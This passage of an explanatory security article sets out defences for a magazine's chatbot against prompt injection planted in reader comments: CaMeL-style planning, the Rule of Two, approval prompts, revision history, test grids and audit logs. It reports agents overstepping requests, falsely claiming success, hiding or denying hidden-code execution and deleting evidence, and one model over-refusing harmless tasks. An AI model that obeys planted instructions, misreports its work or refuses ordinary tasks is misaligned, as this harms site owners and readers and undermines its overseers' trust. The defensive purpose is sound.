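Surapani and colleagues explain this by separating two records. One traces authority from the user to the tool, and the other traces content from its source to the action it influences. A token belongs to the first record. The content API never receives the second, which is the only one that includes the commenter.

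## Preventing permitted actions that nobody requested

When the editor asks for a summary and a reader's comment causes the chatbot to edit page 482 instead, the dispatcher's role check and the editor's token both allow the edit. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies to expect this gap, because a valid credential doesn't establish which specific actions are authorized.

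The magazine can still prevent the edit. Its software can decide which tool calls to make before any model reads the comments, remove the edit tool from any conversation that contains those comments, or show the editor the exact change and wait for her answer. If these measures fail, drafts and revision history limit the damage. The measures that give the strongest guarantees also block the most work an editor might want done.

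### Planning before reading

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built on this idea in 2025 with a system called CaMeL, which adds labels that follow each piece of data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes its main parts. A request goes through five steps:

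1. The privileged model, or planner, sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fixes the possible tool calls and their order.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores tool results in the program's variables, and the planner never reads them.
3. Where the program needs to make sense of outside text, it calls the quarantined model, which returns a value such as a date or a summary.
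4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it, and keeps track of which values depend on which others.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels on the arguments with a security policy and refuses the call if the policy forbids it.

For the editor's summary, the planner might write this program:

```python
page = search_pages(query="museum")
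summary = quarantined_model(
    "Summarise the readers' comments.", page.comments)
show_to_user(summary)
```

The program doesn't call edit_page, and the comment can't add the call. The quarantined model may follow the instructions in the comment, but the worst it can produce is a bad summary. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches the same result in a formal model of this design, where an injection can't add a call and can only make an answer wrong.

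A fixed plan also protects an edit the editor requested. A token for page 482 couldn't stop the model from changing the ticket link while it corrected the opening date. With a fixed plan, the planner copies "opens on 12 May" and "opens on 14 May" from her message into the program before anything reads the comment. Only the page number comes from a tool result, and the program should take it from the database's ID field rather than have the quarantined model look for it in the text.

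The labels matter when a requested edit uses text from elsewhere. Suppose the editor asks the chatbot to update page 482 with a sentence about the museum's plans, and the search returns the unpublished interview, which is labelled as readable only by staff. The new sentence depends on the interview, so a policy against putting staff-only text on public pages stops the edit. CaMeL's interpreter attaches the labels, so a hijacked model can't simply omit one, as it could in one of DelegateGuard's tests.

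### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured how much work CaMeL prevents. They adapted AgentDojo, the test set on which Progent reduced attacks, by dividing its tools among specialised agents under an orchestrator that assigned the work. Each agent ran CaMeL with no data policies, so the results show only the effect of the fixed plan. Each model attempted 97 ordinary tasks and 949 tasks containing an attack.

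| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-4.1 completed about half as many tasks as before, but the drop was much smaller for the two strongest models. Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the test environment looked like an attack. On the other 45, its completion rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

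Most of the lost tasks needed a step that became clear only after a tool returned its result. An ordinary agent can add that step, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths in its program. The planner also has to know the format of each result in advance, so the researchers added full descriptions of what every tool returns. Writing these descriptions for the magazine's four tools would be a small, one-time job.

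CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by 13.4 percentage points for no measured gain in security, since no attack had succeeded without it. This may not mean that a strong model can do without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the lack of successful attacks may reflect the attacks in the test set, and *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take this seriously. Its software repeatedly rewrites an attack based on how well earlier versions worked. A classifier called PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded.

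CaMeL limits tool calls without relying on any model to recognise an attack, which is a better argument for it than the measured reduction. It is less certain how many tasks the magazine's chatbot would lose, because the test used several agents and a single chatbot with four tools may lose fewer. Ilia Shumailov, one of the researchers, also helped to create CaMeL, though the study reports a serious weakness in it.

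### Where outside text still gets through

That weakness appears when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked the system to send a summary to a coworker on Slack. The orchestrator's program put the summary into its message to a notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole message, including the planted instruction, as its user's request, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Every successful attack on CaMeL in the main test worked this way.

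Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. Its interpreter rejects any instruction from one agent to another if the instruction depends on a tool result. No attack succeeded against it, but the share of tasks GPT-5.5 completed fell further, to 66.0%.

The magazine could have the same problem with a single chatbot. If the planner's input for the editor's next message includes the summary of the comments, text derived from the comments reaches the planner. The software can show her the summary but leave it out of the planner's input. She would then have to spell out her next request, because the planner couldn't interpret "fix the second problem on that list".

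*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal account of how information moves through such systems, also criticises CaMeL because its interpreter can miss a dependency that arises from a choice between branches. For example, a program might check whether the director's interview mentions a resignation, then write "yes" or "no" on a public page. Both words were in the program from the start, so they may carry no staff-only label, but readers still learn something from the interview. The interpreter can also leak information when CaMeL retries a program after the policy has refused a call, since each refusal reveals something about the data.

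Outside text can also influence which branch runs. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen and kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. In one attack, they disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan already contained a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence but leaves open how to check the meaning of free-form text, such as the body of a magazine article, in an otherwise valid request.

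Attackers can also supply false data instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that, in tests, such attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 25.0% with CaMeL's fixed plan, and 23.1% with the fixed plan plus CaMeL's labels and policies.

### When the comments decide what to do

Ma and colleagues sort requests by how much the user leaves open. If the editor asks the chatbot to change the date to 14 May, she has specified both the action and its details. If she asks it to correct the opening date using the readers' comments, she has specified the action, but the new date comes from a comment. CaMeL can run that request, although a reader could supply a false date.

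She might instead ask the chatbot to go through the comments and do whatever readers ask for. One reader has reported a broken link, another wants a separate page for the museum's address, and a third is complaining about the café. The planner would have to choose between edit_page, copy_page and no action before reading any of these comments. Foerster and colleagues describe the same limit in CaMeL and in Fides, a similar system that plans one step at a time with the outside text hidden.

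If the planner wrote a branch for each kind of request it could foresee, the comments would determine which branch runs, and a reader who asked for a new ticket link might get one. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often on requests that leave the action open, because the user has asked the model to take instructions from the text. CaMeL can't separate good instructions from bad in that situation, so someone has to review the proposed changes.

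### Separating reading from writing

A simpler approach is to restrict what the chatbot can do once it has read something from an outsider. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state that after a model has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. They describe six designs that apply this principle to varying degrees, including the two-model design and CaMeL's program.

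| Design | How the magazine could use it | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | the model matches a request to a predefined action and never sees the result | summaries, and requests the developer didn't foresee |
| Plan, then execute | the model lists its calls before reading anything | new steps based on a result |
| Map-reduce | a separate model reads each comment and returns only a category | a free-text summary |
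| Dual LLM | a model without tools writes the summary, which the planner never sees | decisions by the planner based on the text |
| Code, then execute | the planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | steps missing from the program |
| Context minimisation | the software removes the user's message after the model has chosen a call | answers that respond to the user's wording |

Context minimisation is meant to guard against hostile users, so it would do little about the comment. If an assistant plans its calls before executing them, an instruction it reads later can't change which calls it makes but may still change their arguments. For example, if the assistant plans to read a calendar and email the day's schedule to the user's boss, an instruction in the calendar can still change the body of the email.

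Map-reduce would suit an editor looking for readers' corrections. For each comment, an isolated model could choose "correction", "question" or "other", and ordinary code would reject any other output. The editor would then read the list of comments labelled "correction". A hostile comment could end up on that list but couldn't affect how the software sorts the others, and its text would never reach a model that can edit content.

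#### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule of thumb for deciding when a combination becomes too dangerous. Until models can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

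The editor's chatbot reads comments, can find unpublished drafts and can edit pages. An agent that needs all three abilities in a single session requires supervision, such as human approval.

The magazine could give up A by letting the chatbot edit but hiding readers' text from it, but then the chatbot couldn't write the summary. The magazine could instead give up C by having the chatbot write the summary without access to any editing tool, which would inconvenience the editor only when she wanted a change.

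Giving up B is of limited use. A developer might hide the unpublished drafts but still let the chatbot read comments and use edit_page. A comment could then still get the chatbot to change the ticket link, because that attack needs no private data. Meta's wording covers sensitive systems as well as data, and the live site should count as a sensitive system. An agent without B would then have to work on a test copy of the magazine.

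Meta allows an agent to switch between pairs of properties within a session if the switch breaks the path of an attack. The magazine's chatbot could start each conversation with its editing tools available. If a tool result contained a reader's text, the dispatcher would disable copy_page, edit_page and publish_page before passing the result to the model. These tools would stay disabled until the editor started a new conversation with an empty context.

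This takes less work than CaMeL, but the software has to know who wrote each passage. If search_pages returns comments together with articles, almost every search will disable editing. The magazine could limit search_pages to article text and add a separate tool for reading comments. Contributors can plant instructions too, so their drafts would need the same treatment as comments when an editor opens them.

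To fix the article after reading the summary, the editor has to start a new conversation and type the correction herself. If she pastes in the summary, she may include the hostile instruction, which the software will treat as her own message.

### Asking the editor to approve

An approval step gives back some of that convenience. The chatbot may read the comments and propose an edit, but the dispatcher holds the call until the editor accepts it. How much this protects her depends on what she sees. A prompt that says "The assistant wants to update a page. Allow?" gives her almost no basis for refusing. The software could show her this instead:

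```text
Change a published page?
Page:      482, museum article
Visible:   to everyone, immediately
Removed:   ticket link to museum.example
Added:     ticket link to art-shop.example
Read by the model before this proposal: 14 reader comments
[Reject]  [Approve this change]
```

The software has to build the approval prompt from the stored call and the database, because if the model wrote the description, a hijacked model could call the change a typo correction. The approval should apply only to those exact argument values and that version of the page. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites work on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the user approved.

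The prompt alone might alert the editor, since she asked only for a summary. The risk is greater when she has requested an edit. If she asked for a new opening date, a comparison with the new date at the top and the unrequested link further down looks much like what she expected. Showing each change separately, with its own button, would make the extra one harder to miss.

Even a careful editor can overlook what the screen doesn't display, such as private information encoded in non-printing characters, an example given by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. The comparison should therefore show hidden characters and the real destination of each link. She still can't tell from it whether art-shop.example is an honest seller. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. The line about reader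 comments gives her some of that information, but it doesn't establish which comment, if any, caused the change.

#### What is known about approval fatigue

Research on other software gives little reason to trust frequent prompts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* summarises studies finding that few people read or understand the permission screens shown during app installation, and that people accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate without much thought. Other studies found that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design.

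*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about agents that work with files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of these, users had allowed the agent to act without asking them, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative (some reports must fall into both groups). One prompt requested approval to run a script whose ordinary name gave no indication of the code inside. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often people approve harmful actions.

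Frequent approval can also mislead the designer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on permission decisions by people who work in software, points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A chatbot that stopped asking the editor after her twentieth approval could therefore be dropping the approval step when she had already stopped checking the requests.

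*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) rates text comparisons and abstract plans as the most informative of the existing designs for approval prompts, but most prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. Only one approach is claimed to combine high security with low user fatigue. It screens actions by risk and interrupts the user for the dangerous ones, but no production system had adopted it when the paper was written.

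None of this evidence measures how many editors would approve a false ticket link when shown a clear comparison. Editors at the magazine have it easier than programmers in one way, because a single correction produces one prompt, whereas a coding agent may produce hundreds in a session. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think approval would be a light burden in a desktop email assistant, where users expect to review what it sends, and a heavier one through a voice interface. They consider it impractical for coding agents.

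The magazine can limit the number of prompts by sorting calls before anyone sees them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first refuses forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The gate classifies actions by how much damage they could do and whether someone can undo them. Searches for published articles could run without a prompt, while edits to public pages would wait for approval.

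### Limiting damage that lasts

Some harmful edits will still get through, so the magazine needs a way to undo them. The edit_page tool can save its new text as a draft and leave the public page unchanged. In standard WordPress, saving a change to a published page makes it public immediately, so the tool would have to store the proposed version separately until an editor approved it. She would approve it on the ordinary editing screen, where she can read the sentence in context, perhaps after a break.

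WordPress also keeps earlier versions of a page's title and text unless the site owner has turned this off. An editor who notices the wrong ticket link can restore the previous version in a few clicks. The chatbot's credential shouldn't be able to delete these revisions. Permanently deleting a page also deletes its revisions, so if the magazine adds a delete tool, the tool should only move pages to the trash.

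Restoring the text doesn't undo what happened in the meantime. If page 482 gets 50 visits an hour and nobody notices the false link for six hours, the link will have been shown 300 times, and some readers may have paid for tickets that don't exist. The software could reduce that number by holding each chatbot edit for half an hour before publishing it and sending the comparison to the page's author, who could cancel the edit. This works only if the author reads the message in time. It also delays urgent corrections, though editors could make those by hand.

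A rate limit controls how far an attack can spread. If each user were limited to ten edits an hour across all conversations, a hijacked chatbot couldn't replace the links on every page overnight. The first false link would still go through because it looks like any other edit.

#### Copying can't be undone

These measures work much better for altered text than for disclosed text. If a comment gets the chatbot to paste part of the unpublished interview into page 482, an editor can restore the page from its revision history, but readers, search engines and news feeds may already have copies. A rate limit doesn't help much either, because a single edit can disclose the whole interview.

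A copy of the interview in a contributor's draft would disclose it to her even if the draft remained unpublished, as with the restricted ticket in AppOmni's test. Saving changes as drafts therefore protects against disclosure only if everyone who can read the draft is also allowed to read the text in it.

A developer who sorts tools by name could easily mistake edit_page for the riskier tool, because it overwrites something and copy_page doesn't. The gate should compare who can read the source with who can read the destination. If the destination has more readers, the gate should refuse the call or ask for approval, whichever tool the model chose.

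*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts could show whether an action can be undone, with a stronger warning or an extra confirmation when it can't. The prompt for the ticket link could tell the editor that she can restore the old version later. The prompt for the interview text should name the people who could read it and tell her that removing the text later won't delete their copies.

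## Testing the limits and tracing what the chatbot changed

A sound policy can still fail on the live site if, for example, the developer forgot to connect one tool to it. The magazine's owner can find such gaps by listing what the chatbot can do, trying each function as each kind of user, and comparing the site before and after. The tests will miss some attacks, so the owner also needs a log that shows who asked for a change, what text the model had been given, and which version of the page to restore.

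### Listing the functions

The owner could ask the chatbot what it can do, but the answer may be incomplete. Tenable's travel agent listed its actions only after the researchers reworded the question. Models also list abilities they don't have. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of errors in tool-based answers, has a "Missing Tool" category for answers that offer or claim an action no available tool can perform, such as booking a reservation.

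Code and configuration are a better source. The developer can have the dispatcher list the tools it offers each role, with the credential each tool uses. General tools, such as WordPress's execute tool, need a separate entry for everything they can reach. The list should also include functions that other programs can call directly and any agents the chatbot can pass tasks to. Plugin updates can add functions, so a script should compare the list with the previous one after every update.

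### Forty-eight test cases

The magazine has four roles and four tools. Three pages cover the states that matter to its policy: the published museum article (482), the contributor's draft (530), and an editor's unpublished interview (517). This gives 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 cases. The table lists the pages on which each call should succeed; the call should fail on the others. For search_pages, success means the page appears in the results. Each edit changes only the body, and each copy starts as a draft.

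| | search_pages | copy_page | edit_page | publish_page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous visitor | 482 | none | none | none |
| Contributor | 482, 530 | 530 | 530 | none |
| Editor | all three | all three | all three | all three |
| Administrator | all three | all three | all three | all three |

Twenty-nine of the calls should succeed and 19 should be refused. The tester needs both groups because a dispatcher that refused every call would still pass all 19 refusal tests.

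The grid covers only one set of argument values for each tool, so the developer should also test an edit that changes a page's status or owner, a copy that starts out published, a call with two page numbers, and an edit to a contributor's page that is awaiting review.

The first round should send the calls straight to the enforcement point, without involving a model. A script logs in as each test user on a copy of the site, submits the call, records the result and resets the copy. It should also try the 19 forbidden calls at the tools' own web addresses, in case one of them accepts requests that bypass the dispatcher, as AI Engine's server did.

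The tester then makes the same 48 requests in the chat window. This round shows whether the login session reaches the dispatcher and whether the model can still do ordinary work. It tests the permission check poorly, because a model that declines to publish page 517 never sends the call.

The grid also doesn't cover actions the editor didn't request, because it treats every edit by the editor as one that should succeed. In a separate set of tests, the tester should plant instructions in comments and drafts, then have the editor ask the chatbot for a summary. The chatbot should return a correct summary and change no pages. Because the model's output varies, the tester has to repeat each test many times.

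### Judging by the site instead of the reply

The chatbot's reply isn't reliable evidence of what happened. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) used code to compare the final database with the correct one in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by models from eight families. Agents claimed success in 45% of the failed airline runs, 47% of the failed retail runs and 3% of the failed telecom runs. Across all runs, successful or not, agents falsely claimed success in 616, or about 6%.

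The figure may be low for the telecom tasks because the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani also had five models judge runs from their transcripts, including one model that had produced some of the runs. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished.

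An agent can act on its own false claims. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to see a reservation page without taking the snapshot that would have shown it, then used the supposed booking details to add two events to a real calendar. Sub-agents add another source of error. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on a sub-agent's claims without verifying them.

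The dispatcher can prevent some false claims by reporting failures clearly. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. Adding one sentence naming a failure state to the prompt cut the rate about tenfold. When the magazine's dispatcher refuses an edit, it should therefore return an explicit error, so the model is less likely to tell the contributor that her draft has changed.

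Agents can also fail to report things they did. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, gave agents a data-processing task in a folder containing a file with the same name as a trusted Python module. Loading the local file ran hidden code and then passed control to the real module, so the task continued normally. The hidden code ran in 62 of 90 trials across 15 models. In 49 of those 62 trials, the agent's final report didn't mention the security problem. In three reports, including one from a trial with 19 recorded executions, the agent denied that the code had run.

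The final state of the folder could also mislead. In 10 of the 62 trials, the agent deleted or overwrote the file that marked the execution. Yang and colleagues could still reconstruct events because a monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every file change. Their test involved hidden code rather than web pages, but the magazine has the same problem if the chatbot changes a link and later changes it back, because the final text will be correct even though some readers saw the wrong link. The test script should therefore compare the revision history as well as the text, and count the pages in case a call created a new one.

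Reading a draft doesn't change the site. To test whether the chatbot reads drafts, the developer can put a different made-up phrase in each one and search the tool results and chat replies for those phrases.

### What zero failures shows

Suppose the tester runs the comment test 48 times and the model never proposes the edit. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

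$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If no run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6% for 48 runs and about 10% for 29 runs. A model that makes the edit once in every 17 attempts could therefore still pass all 48 runs. The tester would need 299 runs without a failure to bring the bound below 1%.

The bound applies only to the situations that the runs sample at random. Repeating one comment gives a bound for that comment with that model and set-up, but a differently worded comment may work every time. Hand-picked attacks aren't a random sample, so they don't give a bound. ScopeGate's results of 0 out of 48 and 0 out of 29 would give bounds of 6% and 10% if the attacks had been chosen at random, but Mellafe Zuvic chose the first group to probe particular weaknesses, and a model adapted the second to earlier refusals.

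The magazine's grid also has 48 cases, but they are particular calls, and the enforcement point returns the same result each time a call is repeated. A clean run means this version of the code handled those calls correctly, but it doesn't give a failure rate for other calls.

### Scoring useful work and attacks together

A chatbot can avoid every attack by doing nothing, so a security test should also measure how much useful work the chatbot does. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures both. It pairs each user task with an attacker's goal hidden in something the agent will read, then uses code to compare the simulated applications before and after the run. The researchers chose code over a language-model judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

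The original version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs, and reported three figures:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack;
- utility under attack, the share of attacked pairs in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects;
- targeted attack success rate, the share of attacked pairs in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

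In the magazine example, one user task would be the editor's request for a summary, and the attacker's goal would be the new ticket link. An agent that wrote the summary but also changed the link would fail on the second figure as defined here. Not all later users of the test set apply that definition. *SecOPD* (2026) describes the second figure only as success on the user's task during an attack and notes that the metrics aren't mutually exclusive, so the same run could count as both useful and compromised.

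*Render Before Reading* (2026) shows why the attack success rate can mislead on its own. No attack succeeded in its AgentDojo trials with a default prompt, but the agents often put off financial actions when the request left out details, so some of the apparent security may have come from inaction.

Newer versions have more pairs and stronger attackers. *SecOPD* used a version with 949 pairs, 560 of them in a simulated office workspace, so that workspace makes up 59% of any overall average. The model report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) also used 949 pairs, but had Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite each attack up to six times. Ma and colleagues score each rewritten attack across several user requests, because an attacker, like a commenter on the magazine, can't know which request will lead the agent to his text. Across ten defences and five models, they found that most defences either considerably reduced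 the useful work the agent did or were insecure.

These suites can help the developer choose a model, but none of them tests the magazine's tools or policy. The before-and-after method is worth copying for the magazine's own tests.

### A log that separates the two cases

The dispatcher should write a record for every proposed call, including those it refuses, and add the page revision after the tool has run. The model's own summary can't replace these records. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) covers 5,115 sessions with coding agents, whose self-reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of their actions. Half the sessions had 59 actions or more, so a short report had to omit many of them, but an investigator may need to know about any of them.

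The table shows records from two incidents. In the first, an early version of the policy allowed copies by mistake.

| Field | Copied interview | Changed ticket link |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting user | anonymous, with a session number | editor-12 |
| Credential | service credential | delegated token for page 482 |
| Proposed call | copy_page on 517, new status "draft" | edit_page on 482, with the new link |
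| Policy version | 6 | 7 |
| Decision | allowed | allowed |
| Text the model had read | visitor's message, page 517 | editor's message, page 482, 14 reader comments |
| Revision before | page 517, revision 8 | page 482, revision 31 |
| Revision after | new page 561, revision 1 | page 482, revision 32 |

An investigator first checks whether the magazine's rules allowed the user to take the action in question. The visitor had no right to copy the interview, so the copying is the escalation case, and the fault is in version 6 of the policy. The editor was allowed to edit page 482, so the investigator reads her message next. It asks only for a summary, and the new link's address appears in one of the comments, which makes this the unrequested-action case.

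The investigator can't prove from the log that the comment caused the edit, because the software records what the model read but not which passage led to the call. The investigator can rerun the conversation several times on the test copy, with and without the comment. If the edit appears only when the comment is there, the comment probably caused it.

Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call with similar fields: the chain of principals, the operation, the target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the session context, and evidence of where the content came from. The magazine's record adds the policy version, which lets an investigator reproduce the decision, and the revisions, which identify the text to restore. The record should name the credential but never contain the secret. Few people should be able to read the log, because proposed edits can include private text. The chatbot shouldn't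 be able to alter the log.

### Official guidance on logs and agent identity

On 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance. The document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), contains "recommended best practices" and imposes no legal duty. It advises organisations to:

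- give each agent its own cryptographic identity;
- log which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved;
- keep agents from writing to the logs, and hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it;
- compare agents' reports with system logs;
- develop and test procedures for responding to a compromised agent.

One scenario in the guidance describes a confused deputy with access to an organisation's purchasing systems. Because it acts under a trusted identity, its actions look legitimate in the audit logs, which delays detection. The magazine's content API would have the same weakness if it recorded only the administrator account. The guidance also acknowledges that agent logs can become very large and repetitive, and it doesn't set a standard record format. Its advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is hard to reconcile with a public chatbot that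 runs on an administrator's account.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage, with a draft concept paper that requests comments and sets no requirements. In that paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents can log their actions and intent so that nobody can secretly alter the records, and how to link an action to the person who authorized it. They also propose tracking the origin of prompts and other input. The work would begin with agents inside companies and might cover public-facing ones later. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses and is due to present NIST's next steps on 10 November 2026.

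### What to do after an incident

The joint guidance doesn't put the steps of a response in order. For the magazine, a sensible order is to stop further changes, repair the site, and turn the tools back on only after testing:

1. **Disable the write tools.** The developer switches off copy_page, edit_page and publish_page for everyone, including sub-agents, and saves a copy of the logs. If drafts have leaked, search_pages should return only published pages.
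2. **Revoke the credentials.** An attacker may have a copy of a token and use it without the chatbot. The developer replaces the service credential, cancels delegated tokens, and looks for new administrator accounts.
3. **Restore the revisions.** The log identifies the affected pages. If an editor has made a genuine correction since the bad edit, restoring revision 31 would remove it, so somebody must put the correction back. The hostile comment also has to go, both from the page and from the chatbot's knowledge base.
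4. **Look for copied private text.** Staff search published pages, drafts, revisions and stored chats for distinctive sentences from the interview. They remove the copies and list who could have read them.
5. **Fix the check.** After an escalation, the developer corrects the policy or the function that bypassed it. After an unrequested action, the repair might be to withhold edit_page once the model has read comments.
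6. **Retest.** The developer adds the incident to the test set and confirms that the new test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired version. The full grid then runs again before the write tools return.

Restoring revisions won't reverse every action. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites an ABC News report from August about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't put them back. If the magazine later gives its chatbot a tool that sends newsletters, restoring a revision won't recall an email, so before turning that tool on, the developer should work out how staff would correct a mistake.
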